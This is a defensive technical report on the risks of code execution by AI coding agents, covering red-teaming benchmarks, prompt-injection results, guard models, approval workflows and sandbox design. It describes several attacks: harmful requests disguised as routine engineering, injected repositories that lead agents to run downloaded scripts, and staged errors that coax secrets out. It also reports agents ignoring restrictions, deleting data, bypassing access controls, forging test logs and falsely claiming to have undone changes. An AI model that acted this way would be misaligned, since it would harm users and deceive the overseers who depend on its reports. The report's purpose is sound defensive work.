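Four of the five agents complied more than half the time without any trick, so RedCodeAgent's success rate overstates its contribution.

Guo and colleagues also report that RedCodeAgent found 82 "unique vulnerabilities" in OpenCodeInterpreter and 78 in ReAct. A unique vulnerability is a test case in which RedCodeAgent succeeded and every method they compared it with failed. The 82 cases in OpenCodeInterpreter are about 10% of the 810 tested. RedCodeAgent succeeded in about 587 cases altogether, so at least one simpler method also worked in the other 505 or so. The 82 cases may represent fewer than 82 separate flaws that a developer could fix, because each scenario has 30 similar cases and all 82 could come from three scenarios.

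RedCodeAgent could take up to 35 steps per case, and these extra attempts explain part of its advantage, but probably not all of it. Retrying raised the success rate of the best single jailbreak only from 54.7% to 59.1%, and 91% of RedCodeAgent's successes took four steps or fewer.

Some jailbreaks made attacks succeed less often than they did with no jailbreak. AutoDAN, for example, lowered the attack success rate on OpenCodeInterpreter from 55.5% to 29.3%. A jailbreak of a chatbot can succeed by getting it to write something offensive, but a code agent also has to produce a working program, and a garbled request makes that harder.

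### Refusing one wording and running another

Ge and colleagues tested whether an agent that refuses a harmful request will carry it out when it looks like routine engineering. They took harmful goals from RedCode and first asked for each one directly. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the request as an ordinary software task, such as reproducing a crash or checking a setting. If the agent refused or failed, GPT-4.1 revised the request, in up to two rounds of up to four versions each. A separate program determined the outcome from the commands the agent had run and the files it had changed, not from the agent's own account.

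The main experiment covered 12 combinations of agent and model. Averaged over these, the results were:

| Request | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, direct | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Code, disguised and revised | 4% | 23% | 74% |
| English, direct | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| English, disguised and revised | 10% | 37% | 53% |

The paper's summary gives different refusal rates, 44.36% for code and 28.02% for English, but its results table shows that these are the average success rates of the direct requests. The paper subtracts them from the later success rates and describes the difference, 25 to 30 percentage points, as a "gap" between what agents refuse and what they execute. The difference is actually the increase in the success rate.

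The agents refused one wording of a request and executed another. No agent counted as doing both in the same run, because each test can have only one outcome. Since wording affects whether an agent refuses, a company that tests its agent only with blunt requests will get a refusal rate that is a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could do.

Disguising the requests also had less effect than the paper's conclusion suggests. In a separate comparison using ReAct with GPT-4o, disguise alone cut refusals from 38% to 8% but raised the success rate only from 60.4% to 61.1%, because the agent accepted more requests and then failed to carry them out. Success reached 93.7% only when GPT-4.1 could revise the request after seeing what went wrong. The disguised request got several attempts and the direct request only one, so the extra attempts alone probably account for some of the increase.

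Two commercial agents showed the same pattern. On code, success rose from 79.7% to 96.7% for Codex with GPT-5.1, across 570 goals, and from 69.8% to 92.5% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The Claude Code sample was probably much smaller, since its percentages all match whole numbers out of 53. Codex's percentages for requests in English all match whole numbers out of 51.

Contrary to RedCode's finding, the agents refused requests in English more often, on average, than requests written as code. The difference depended heavily on the program around the model. In ReAct, GPT-5.1 refused 12% of direct requests written as code and 86% of those in English. In Codex, it refused 17% of those written as code and 14% of those in English.

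Absolute rates can also differ greatly between laboratories. Plain requests in English succeeded against OpenCodeInterpreter 55% of the time in the RedCodeAgent study but 16% to 23% in this one, depending on the model, even though both studies took their cases from RedCode. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

### Damage during ordinary work

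None of the benchmarks above measures how often an agent wrecks a project while trying to help. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked for such cases in 16,586 public issues from the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models. Votes from three language models narrowed these to 789 that might describe safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547.

Agents have taken harmful actions without anyone attacking the developer. One developer told Claude Code to add new code without modifying any existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have undone the change when it hadn't. Another agent, while debugging a login error, searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and put them in a command that sent them to an outside service.

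An incident could belong to several categories, so these overlap:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction or restriction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroying data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassing access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claiming to have done something it hadn't | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
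| Leaking secrets | 44 | 8.0% |

The researchers rated 326 incidents (60%) as high or critical severity, with critical meaning immediate, irreversible harm. Data loss occurred in 170. An agent's false reports make its other failures worse, because a developer who believes the agent restored a file may not look for a backup until it is too late.

Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, which is a share of complaints. Neither this nor the other percentages are failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint. People also report a deleted project more readily than a minor annoyance, which inflates the share of severe cases.

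The same problem affects the study's comparison of tasks. Over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or setup, but developers may simply use agents for those tasks more than for any others. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude at one point that giving an agent more power to change things makes a serious failure more likely. That is plausible, but they acknowledge in their discussion of limits that their data can't give the risk per task. A vendor could calculate it from its own usage records.

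### What model developers report

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Of three recent cards for Claude models, only one reports a clear improvement in refusing malicious coding requests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding-safety tests, according to the card it shares with Fable 5. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1's refusal rates for malicious coding as comparable to those of recent Claude models.

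OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data. These comparisons are encouraging, but "significantly" is too vague for an operator to estimate the risk.

VentureBeat reported rates for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in coding, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Claude Opus 5. The last two rows below, from SC Media, concern harmful users rather than injected content.

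| Model | Test | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Injection, coding | 200 | None | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Injection, graphical interface | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Injection, graphical interface | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Injection, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Adaptive injection, coding | 200 per scenario | Not given with the rate | 2.09% |
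| Fable 5 | Adaptive injection, coding | 200 per scenario | Not given with the rate | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | Not given with the rate | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | Not given with the rate | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Injection, browser | 129 scenarios | Not given with the rate | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Harmful user, hacking tasks | 400 turns, with rewinding | Not given with the rate | 56.6% |
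| Fable 5 | Harmful user, hacking tasks | 400 turns, with rewinding | On | 5.4% |

In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes approach based on the model's responses. Rewinding let the attacker return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal and try something else. Anthropic notes that most of the hacking tasks were simple, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic tasks.

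The Opus 4.6 rows show that a model's result in one setting may not hold in another. Injection never worked in the coding test, but it usually worked eventually when the model operated a graphical interface. A browser result such as Opus 5's zero is also weak evidence about a coding agent with a shell.

An independent test of Fable 5 had a much worse result than the 0.41% reported in its system card. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) opened ten fresh sessions and asked for a summary of a hostile repository. In four sessions, Fable 5 downloaded a script and ran it without inspecting it. Claude Code's safety classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous content, stopped four others.

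With only ten sessions, the true rate for this attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but even 12% is far above 0.41%. The two results are compatible because the system card's rate covers many attacks, including ones that never work, while veganmosfet first found an attack that worked and then counted how often it succeeded. The system card is therefore more useful for comparing models, while veganmosfet's test better shows what one determined person can achieve.

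A model that does well in one test may not do well in another, even when the same company publishes both results. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The published comparison doesn't give the number of attempts or the safeguards alongside those rates. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent evaluations included in the same system card, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

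### Small rates and repeated attempts

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails 98% of the time, so the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

More generally, for a success rate p and n independent attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

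| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 19% | 56% |

The meaning of a published rate therefore depends on what it counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer.

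Even if an attack fails in all 200 independent test attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%, which would give an attacker a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The same text sent to the same model tends to get similar results, and some agents are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 2% success rate could mean that the attack always works on the agents at two companies in a hundred and never works at the other 98. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen company would then have a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as a single attempt.

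The graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 falls between these extremes. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, but it took 200. Most likely, attempts succeeded often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from failures, as RedCodeAgent does, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. But a defender who notices the first few attempts can block the rest. The 64% figure shows why 2% should not be treated as negligible, but it is not the probability that a particular company will suffer a break-in.

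Whether agents fail independently matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim they get. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned page and the attack works on 0.41% of them, about 41 will run the attacker's code.

### What the tests miss

Most of these experiments run in containers that hold nothing valuable. A script can confirm that a file is gone, but not whether a company would have lost ten minutes of work or its customer records. Ge and colleagues add that agents may refuse less often when an operation has little visible effect, and that their checks can miss partial harm. Production systems also have different tools, permissions and network access, any of which could make the same mistake more or less damaging.

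It is often unclear whether an agent should have refused. RedCode counts an attack as successful when an agent deletes a file or stops a process at its user's request, although users may have every right to do this on their own machines. An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but nobody would use it. Refusal rates for harmful requests should therefore be reported alongside those for legitimate requests, which is why Anthropic's admission that Sonnet 5 over-refuses is as informative as the model's improvement.

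Tests also contain clues that real attacks lack. Some of RedCode's web addresses included words such as "dangerous" and "malicious", and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 noticed them. When they used random characters instead, agents refused less and the attacks succeeded more often. A newer model might recognise the container, or RedCode itself, which has been public since 2024. That could make it more careful than in real use, or less careful if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, and the success rate alone wouldn't show which.

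The academic results are also old for this field. RedCode tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and the newest models in Ge and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The gap between that study's 74% and Fable 5's 0.41% doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away, because the 74% is for harmful requests from a user, after several revisions, and the 0.41% is for injected content. Measuring the change would require running the same test on both generations of models, with the same tools and number of attempts.

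## What can be checked before code runs?

Before passing a model's program or command to an interpreter or shell, an agent's software can inspect the code, ask a person about it, or refuse to run it. These checks are needed because no model refuses hostile code reliably enough, but each check reveals only part of what the code will do.

### OWASP's seven guidelines

OWASP gives seven guidelines for preventing ASI05. The table groups them by main purpose and simplifies the wording that Velida reproduces.

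| Guideline | What it asks for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Output handling | Treat whatever the model writes as untrusted, and validate it before another component uses it | Checking code |
| 2. Production systems | Give agents no direct access to live systems, and test generated software with hostile inputs before release | Limiting authority |
| 3. No eval | Ban eval in production, use safe interpreters, and apply taint tracking to generated code | Removing executors |
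| 4. Execution environment | Never run as administrator, limit network and file access, block packages with known flaws, and record changes to important files | Containing execution |
| 5. Design | Isolate each session, grant minimal permissions, refuse when something fails, and put a check between writing code and running it | Limiting authority |
| 6. Approvals | Have a person approve runs with elevated privileges, and keep the list of automatic runs under version control | Limiting authority |
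| 7. Analysis and monitoring | Scan code before it runs, watch it while it runs, look for prompt injection, and log everything | Checking code |

OWASP's early public draft of ASI05 broadly matches five of these but lacks the ban on eval and the rule about production systems. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a vendor's set of controls derived from the final list, includes both, which supports Velida's version.

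The guidelines overlap in purpose. The third removes an executor but also includes a check, and the fourth combines a sandbox with a package scan. Removing an executor is the most dependable measure because nobody then has to judge whether the code is safe. Velida argues that the other guidelines still apply to an agent without an interpreter, because its tool arguments, container and release process still need protection.

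The guidelines, as Velida quotes them, don't specify which measure to adopt first. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, treats a generative model's output as untrusted and recommends running it without special privileges. On that view, an operator should limit what code can access before spending much effort inspecting it.

### Checking a single value

Values with a narrow meaning are the easiest to check. Velida's health-data agent rejects date ranges longer than 365 days and returns at most 50 records at a time. Velida also suggests tests that send hostile text in place of a date and confirm that the tool rejects it.

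The tool in Velida's code checks that the date parses, but then builds a web address from the original text. The parser accepts several date formats, including some with slashes, which also separate the parts of a web address. Building the address from the parsed date would be safer, because the tool would then use exactly the value it had checked.

### Command allowlists

Commands are hard to check because a single line of text can trigger almost any action. A command allowlist names the commands that an agent may run without asking for approval. Checking a command against the list takes almost no time, and instructions on a web page can't create an exception to it.

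But the list only describes the command, and the program's behaviour often depends on something else:

| Allowed program | What it seems to allow | What decides which code runs |
|---|---|---|
| python | Running the project's scripts | The file or text in its arguments |
| make | Building the project | The build instructions in the project's Makefile |
| npm | Installing packages and running tests | The project's package file and the packages themselves |
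| git | Tracking versions | Its options and settings, some of which start other programs |

An allowlist that permits Python by name permits every Python program. Allowing make is almost as permissive if the agent can edit the Makefile, because it can add a step to the file and then run make. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists other files that tools execute automatically during a build, test or installation, including Dockerfiles and the workflow files of automated build services. It advises reviewers to flag any AI-written change that adds downloads or shell commands to these files.

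Researchers have also bypassed command validators in coding agents with inputs that the validator and the shell parse differently. Starting the program directly from the parsed command, without a shell, avoids much of this problem.

A good allowlist entry covers a whole operation, such as running one named test suite with fixed arguments. Narrow entries mean more interruptions for the user, so developers are tempted to widen them. The allowlist also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. OWASP's draft advised operators to review the allowlist often and to add a deny list, which would include items such as the system's password file. A deny list is weaker than an allowlist because it permits anything its author forgot, whereas a forgotten entry in an allowlist only causes an unnecessary refusal.

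### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. This short example lists the functions that a generated program calls:

```python
import ast

program = """
total = sum(prices)
report = open(path, "w")
print(total, file=report)
"""

calls = [n.func.id for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(program))
         if isinstance(n, ast.Call)]
# ['sum', 'open', 'print']
```

The check finds that the program opens a file, and a slightly longer version could detect that it opens the file for writing. Neither version can determine which file, because `path` gets its value only when the program runs. The program is harmless if `path` names a new report, but it changes what the next build runs if `path` names one of the project's build scripts. A rule against `open` would block the program in both cases.

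Real scanners do much more than this. They can detect dangerous functions, keys written into the code, and packages with published flaws. But they can't examine code that the program downloads later, the method 0DIN's demonstration used. They also can't determine what the user wanted. A program that deletes last year's invoices looks the same whether an employee asked for the deletion or the instruction came from text in a supplier's spreadsheet.

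A warning from a scanner is therefore more informative than the absence of one. False alarms are also a bigger nuisance in scans of an agent's program than in scans of agent frameworks. The agent is waiting to run its program, whereas a developer can spend days on the warnings about a framework.

Velida's release process scans the agent's container once per release, because the agent generates no code. It stops the release only if the scan finds a high or critical flaw that has a fix. This is sensible, but a company whose agent writes programs also needs a scan before each run.

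Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent wrote them. OWASP's cheat sheet warns that coding agents may delete a failing test, weaken it, or write one that expects the wrong answer. Somebody other than the agent should write the hostile tests in the second guideline, and a person should review every test that the agent removes.

### Taint tracking while the program runs

Taint tracking, the method behind CaMeL, can look at actual values because it works during the run and makes its decision just before each dangerous call. With the supplier's spreadsheet, it might work like this:

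```python
amounts = read_column("amount")        # untrusted
address = read_cell("comments", 212)   # untrusted
total = sum(amounts)                   # untrusted, because amounts is
save_report(total)                     # allowed
send_report(total, to=address)         # blocked
```

The operator's rule here allows untrusted data to appear in a report but not to determine who receives the report. A static check would detect two ordinary function calls, but the tracker has recorded that the address came from the supplier's comments.

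As with provenance labels, some influence goes unrecorded, such as when a program uses the supplier's text to choose between two approved addresses. The "untrusted" label can also be lost when one program saves a value to a file and another reads it.

Taint tracking is hardest when untrusted data ends up in the program's own text. If the model reads the supplier's comment before writing the program, it can copy the address into the code as a constant, and the interpreter will then treat the address as coming from the program's author. To be safe, the tracker has to treat everything in that program as untrusted, or the model has to write the program before it reads the spreadsheet. OWASP recommends taint tracking on generated code in a short guideline that doesn't address this problem.

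### A second model as guard

A guard model reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Unlike an allowlist or a simple scanner, it can compare a command with the user's request. However, an attacker may have influenced some of the text it reads, and false comments in code have misled reviewing models. Its decision can also depend on whether the agent writes the same action as a tool call or as a command.

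Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, published in October, tested this by writing each action in several ways. Booking a hotel, for example, might look like this:

```text
JSON:    {"tool": "reserve_hotel", "hotel": "Riverside"}
Python:  reserve_hotel(hotel="Riverside")
Shell:   reserve_hotel --hotel Riverside
```

The researchers took actions from existing safety benchmarks, where they were already labeled as safe or unsafe. A program converted each action from JSON into Python and shell, then converted each version back to confirm that the tool and its arguments hadn't changed. The user's request and the earlier conversation stayed the same. The researchers didn't run any of the actions because the experiment measured only the guards' decisions. As controls, they added a trailing space to some actions and the description of a code tool to others.

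The paper counts eleven guards, including Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, the second time with the user's request hidden. The table omits that second run and shows the other ten guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, where 868 of the 1,220 actions were benign.

| Guard | Benign actions blocked in JSON | Change in Python (points) | Change in shell (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 |
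| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The first five are specialised guards for agents, and the others are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. In the shell form, four of the specialised guards blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the benign actions. StepGuard barely changed, and Gemini made the same decisions in all three forms.

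A stable guard can still perform poorly. Qwen blocked about a third of benign actions whichever way the agent wrote them. Of the four unstable guards, all but TS-Guard had been built to judge plans or whole sequences of actions, so their results were weak from the start. Their shifts are better evidence of instability than of how well they would perform in their intended role.

TS-Guard is the clearest warning because it did well on actions in JSON form. In shell form, it caught about 95% of the unsafe actions instead of 88%, but it also raised many more false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 JSON actions TS-Guard would catch 88 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,800 false alarms. With shell commands, it would catch about 95 and raise about 29,000. On a larger benchmark that its developers had used, switching to shell form raised its false-positive rate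 by 38 percentage points.

The effect was smaller on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the user makes the harmful request. The same four guards' block rates for benign actions were 11 to 17 percentage points higher in shell form, while Gemini's was 3.4 points higher and Nemotron's was 5.8 points lower. These figures are less precise because AgentHarm supplied only 206 benign actions.

StepGuard's developers trained it on pairs with the same context but different actions, which might explain its stability. Demirkiran and Ernstberger decline to draw that conclusion from five specialised guards.

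One proposed repair is a parser of about forty lines that turns the Python or shell text back into the original tool call before the guard checks it. The guard then makes the same decision it made for the original call. This works because every test command was a single call to a known tool. A real program with loops, downloads and several commands has no equivalent tool call to recover.

The agent's explanation of what it is doing also affects what a guard blocks. Without it, the rate at which Claude blocked benign actions on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points, while AgentDoG's rose by 11.9 points. Hiding the explanation therefore does not reliably improve a guard. Operators should test a guard on commands their own agent writes, with and without explanations, and count the benign ones it blocks.

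### Which runs need approval?

Having a person review every doubtful command would not make up for the false alarms from a guard like TS-Guard. Reviewing the 29,000 false alarms at 30 seconds each would take about 240 hours, compared with 65 hours for the JSON version. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that people who review all actions end up approving them automatically. OWASP's threats guide describes attackers who cause the same problem by flooding reviewers with requests until the reviewers stop reading carefully, and it recommends limiting how many requests an agent can make.

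AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into those that run automatically, those that notify someone and those that wait for approval, according to their impact and whether anyone can undo them. Applied to code, with OWASP's concerns in mind, that might look like this:

| Proposed run | Decision |
|---|---|
| Calculations on copied files, with no network or credentials | Run and log |
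| Edits to ordinary project files that a person will review later | Run and notify |
| New packages, or changes to build scripts and the agent's rule files | Ask first |
| Administrator rights, live systems, payments or permanent deletion | Ask someone with authority over the system |
| Turning off logging or loosening the approval rules | Refuse |

Permission categories have to describe what the code can do. GitLab's software development platform, as described in *Agent tool governance*, sorts tools into read, write and delete, and lets administrators allow each tool, require approval for it or deny it. This works well for tools that do only one of these things, but a shell can do all three, so a single setting for it will be too strict for listing a folder or too loose for deleting one.

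Velida's read-only agent doesn't need approval prompts, because users delete conversations themselves with a control on the page that the agent can't operate. OWASP's cheat sheet notes that many developers turn on automatic acceptance. Their agents then run with the developer's full permissions. Automatic acceptance is reasonable in a disposable environment that holds nothing valuable, but not on a laptop that holds the company's keys.

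### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer should see the code itself, because the model's description may repeat the attacker's story, as it did when Claude Code attributed a stranger's command to the maintainer. The request for approval should include:

- the exact program or command, with the actual values filled in, and any script it will start
- the machine and account it will use, and the credentials and network destinations it can reach
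- the files it will change, shown before and after where possible
- the user's original request, and the outside material the agent has read since
- whether anyone can undo the result.

For destructive actions, LatticeFlow's controls call for a dry run, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. A dry run is useful for a trusted deployment tool. But a hostile program could behave well during the dry run and differently afterwards, so the reviewer still needs to see the code.

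Sources disagree about where the summaries shown to reviewers should come from. LatticeFlow calls for plain-language descriptions of the risk that don't come from the model's own reasoning, while OWASP's threats guide recommends AI-assisted explanations to help reviewers decide faster. Ordinary software can supply the most important facts, such as "this command can delete 400 files", and a model's explanation can appear below them, labelled as the model's own.

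A person's approval, like a reviewing agent's, should cover one exact version of the code, including any scripts it calls. It should be valid for only one run and expire soon after it is given. If nobody answers in time, the software should refuse the run. AWS recommends naming a second reviewer for when the first is unavailable. This makes people less likely to turn off approval prompts because work has stopped.

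### What to log

An investigator needs more than a list of tool names to reconstruct how untrusted text became a running program. Velida's conversation log saves the name of each function the agent called but not its arguments. A separate trace of web requests may supply the missing details for that agent. For a coding agent, the same kind of log might contain only repeated "shell" entries, with no record of which commands ran.

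For each run, the log should identify the documents and messages the agent had read, and keep the exact code with its hash. It should also record the model and agent versions, the account and permissions, the result of every check, the start and finish times, and any files changed, programs started and network connections made. If a person approved the run, AWS recommends recording who approved it, when and why.

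The log should also include refusals, because ten refused versions of a command followed by an accepted one may mean an attacker was searching for wording that works. OWASP's threats guide suggests flagging high-risk actions that reviewers first reject and later approve, and chains of commands that together get around a policy.

The code under investigation must not be able to edit its own record. The agent's software should send each entry to a separate system as soon as the event occurs, and it should have permission to add entries there but not to change or delete them. Commands and their output can contain passwords and customer data, so the software should remove secrets before storing them, and the operator should limit who can read the rest.

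## How strong must the sandbox be?

No check catches every hostile program, so an operator has to plan for some of them running. The harm such a program can do depends on how hard the sandbox is to escape and on what the operator has left inside it or connected to it. The spreadsheet agent is safer in an ordinary container with no network access or passwords than in the strongest virtual machine that has network access and contains passwords.

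### What each type shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, which programs use by sending it requests called system calls. If the code in a sandbox uses the same kernel as the host, a bug in how that kernel handles a request can let the code escape the sandbox.

Restrictions within the programming language, such as PandasAI's bans on certain functions, offer the least protection, because a single unblocked way around them exposes the application's whole process. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, concluded that filtering generated code can't replace a sandbox, according to a summary on daily.dev.

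WebAssembly is a program format that browsers and some servers can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions that the host program gives it. If none of those functions opens files, the program can't open a file. Pyodide and mcp-run-python both work this way. The OWASP guideline that Velida quotes recommends mcp-run-python as a framework sandbox. Code can escape only through a bug in the software that runs WebAssembly or through a host function that gives it too much access. Pyodide lets Python call the JavaScript around it, so anyone running it on a server has to restrict that JavaScript too.

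Operating systems can also restrict an ordinary process. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process can open, and seccomp filters its system calls. Seccomp can block a type of call altogether, but it can't read the file name a call refers to, so it can't allow one file and refuse another, as Landlock can. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system and, if the operator wants, no network. The macOS equivalent, Seatbelt, applies a written profile of permitted actions.

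Any program the restricted process starts inherits its limits. An agent's own checks can't achieve this, because the agent can't monitor what a command does once that command has started a second program. NVIDIA's January 2026 *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system.

A container gives code a separate view of the system, its own files, and limits on memory and processor time. It is easier to copy and delete than a hand-made process sandbox. But code in a container still sends requests to the host's kernel, so a container is harder to escape only if its settings are stricter than the process sandbox's.

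gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker would usually need one bug in gVisor and another in the protection behind it.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, which processor features isolate from the host's. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leaves out most of a full virtual machine's simulated hardware, so it starts faster and has less code to attack. Both kinds still share the processor and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and these can have bugs too.

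| Type | What it shares with the host | Time to start | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-language restriction | The application's whole process | None | Almost none |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs it, and the functions it provides | Under a millisecond for a small program, up to seconds for a full Python | Slower computation |
| Process sandbox | The kernel | Milliseconds | Very small |
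| Container | The kernel | Tenths of a second | Very small |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Tenths of a second | Small for arithmetic, larger for programs that open many files |
| Firecracker microVM | The hypervisor and the processor | At most 125 milliseconds | At most 5 MiB of memory, plus what the guest system uses |

Firecracker's figures are the limits in its specification for a minimal machine. The others are rough orders of magnitude for software that is already on the disk. None of the figures includes the time to load Python's data libraries, which can take longer than starting the sandbox.

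Speed is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker sandbox. NVIDIA says that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the model calls. If a model takes five seconds to write a program, a 125-millisecond delay adds 2.5%. The work of setting up and maintaining a stronger sandbox is a bigger drawback. Firecracker needs a Linux host with hardware virtualization, which many rented cloud machines lack, and somebody has to keep the guest's kernel and files up to date.

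### A perfect virtual machine with a key in it

Suppose the company runs the spreadsheet agent in a virtual machine that nobody can break out of, and gives the agent the key to the invoice database and an ordinary internet connection. The injected program can still read the key and send it to the attacker without escaping the virtual machine, because the operator made both the key and the connection available to programs running inside it.

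| Key inside | Open connection | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The key, which works from anywhere until someone revokes it |
| Yes | No | The key, if the agent repeats it in an answer the attacker can read |
| No | Yes | The spreadsheet, and a way to attack other machines on the network |
| No | No | Influence over the answer |

NVIDIA's red team managed the second of these. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks on a range of agents, most of them connected to a chat. Where egress controls worked, the testers couldn't open their own connection to the machine and had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained several secrets by giving the agent legitimate-looking jobs that caused errors, then pretending to discover with it that the errors had to do with the secrets, which the agent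 then printed in the chat.

For that attack to work, the attacker must be able to read the agent's answers. A dishonest employee can do this, but the supplier who plants a cell in a spreadsheet can't, so blocking the network protects the company better against the supplier. Removing the key protects the company against both.

### Four limits that depend on each other

A sandbox has to limit files, network, credentials and resources together, because a gap in one can undo another.

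Even with the network closed, code that can write anywhere can change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA gives the example of the settings file that a shell executes whenever it starts. NVIDIA therefore requires the operating system to block writes outside the project folder, and to block changes to the agent's own configuration files even inside that folder. It only recommends limits on reading, although it notes that unrestricted reading exposes secrets and source code.

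An allowlist of websites can still let data out, because it limits which sites the code can reach but not which accounts the code uses there. If the list includes a popular file-hosting service, the attacker's program can upload the spreadsheet to the attacker's own account on that service. DNS, which 0DIN's demonstration used to deliver its code, can also carry data out, so NVIDIA advises operators to allow lookups only through trusted servers.

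Credentials make a permitted connection dangerous. A program that may contact only the company's payment provider can do little without a key. The usual remedy is a broker, a separate process that holds the real key and issues short-lived tokens that each work for one task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies a similar rule to companies that test its models, under which even the key for calling the model stays outside the sandbox. As in the refund example, hostile code can still use whatever access the broker grants.

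Without resource limits, one program can fill the memory or start processes until the host stops responding. OWASP recommends capping processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. These caps also limit how much free computing an attacker gets. If each run gets one processor core for 60 seconds, 1,000 hostile runs a day yield less than 17 hours of processor time.

### The spreadsheet agent in a sandbox

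The spreadsheet agent needs very little to do its job. Its main program, which calls the model and holds the key for doing so, can stay outside. Each program that the model writes gets a fresh container, started like this:

```text
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
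  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/41/out,dst=/out \
  spreadsheet-tools python /in/program.py
```

The first line deletes the container after the run, disconnects it from the network, makes the container's own files read-only, and runs the program as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator account. The second removes the special privileges Linux can grant a process and stops the program from gaining new ones. The third limits memory, processor use and the number of processes.

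The container shares only the two mounted folders with the host. The program can read but not change the folder that holds the spreadsheet and the program's own code. It can write to disk only in the other folder, which is for results. Docker passes on the host's environment variables only if the operator tells it to, so the program finds no keys unless someone has built one into the container's image.

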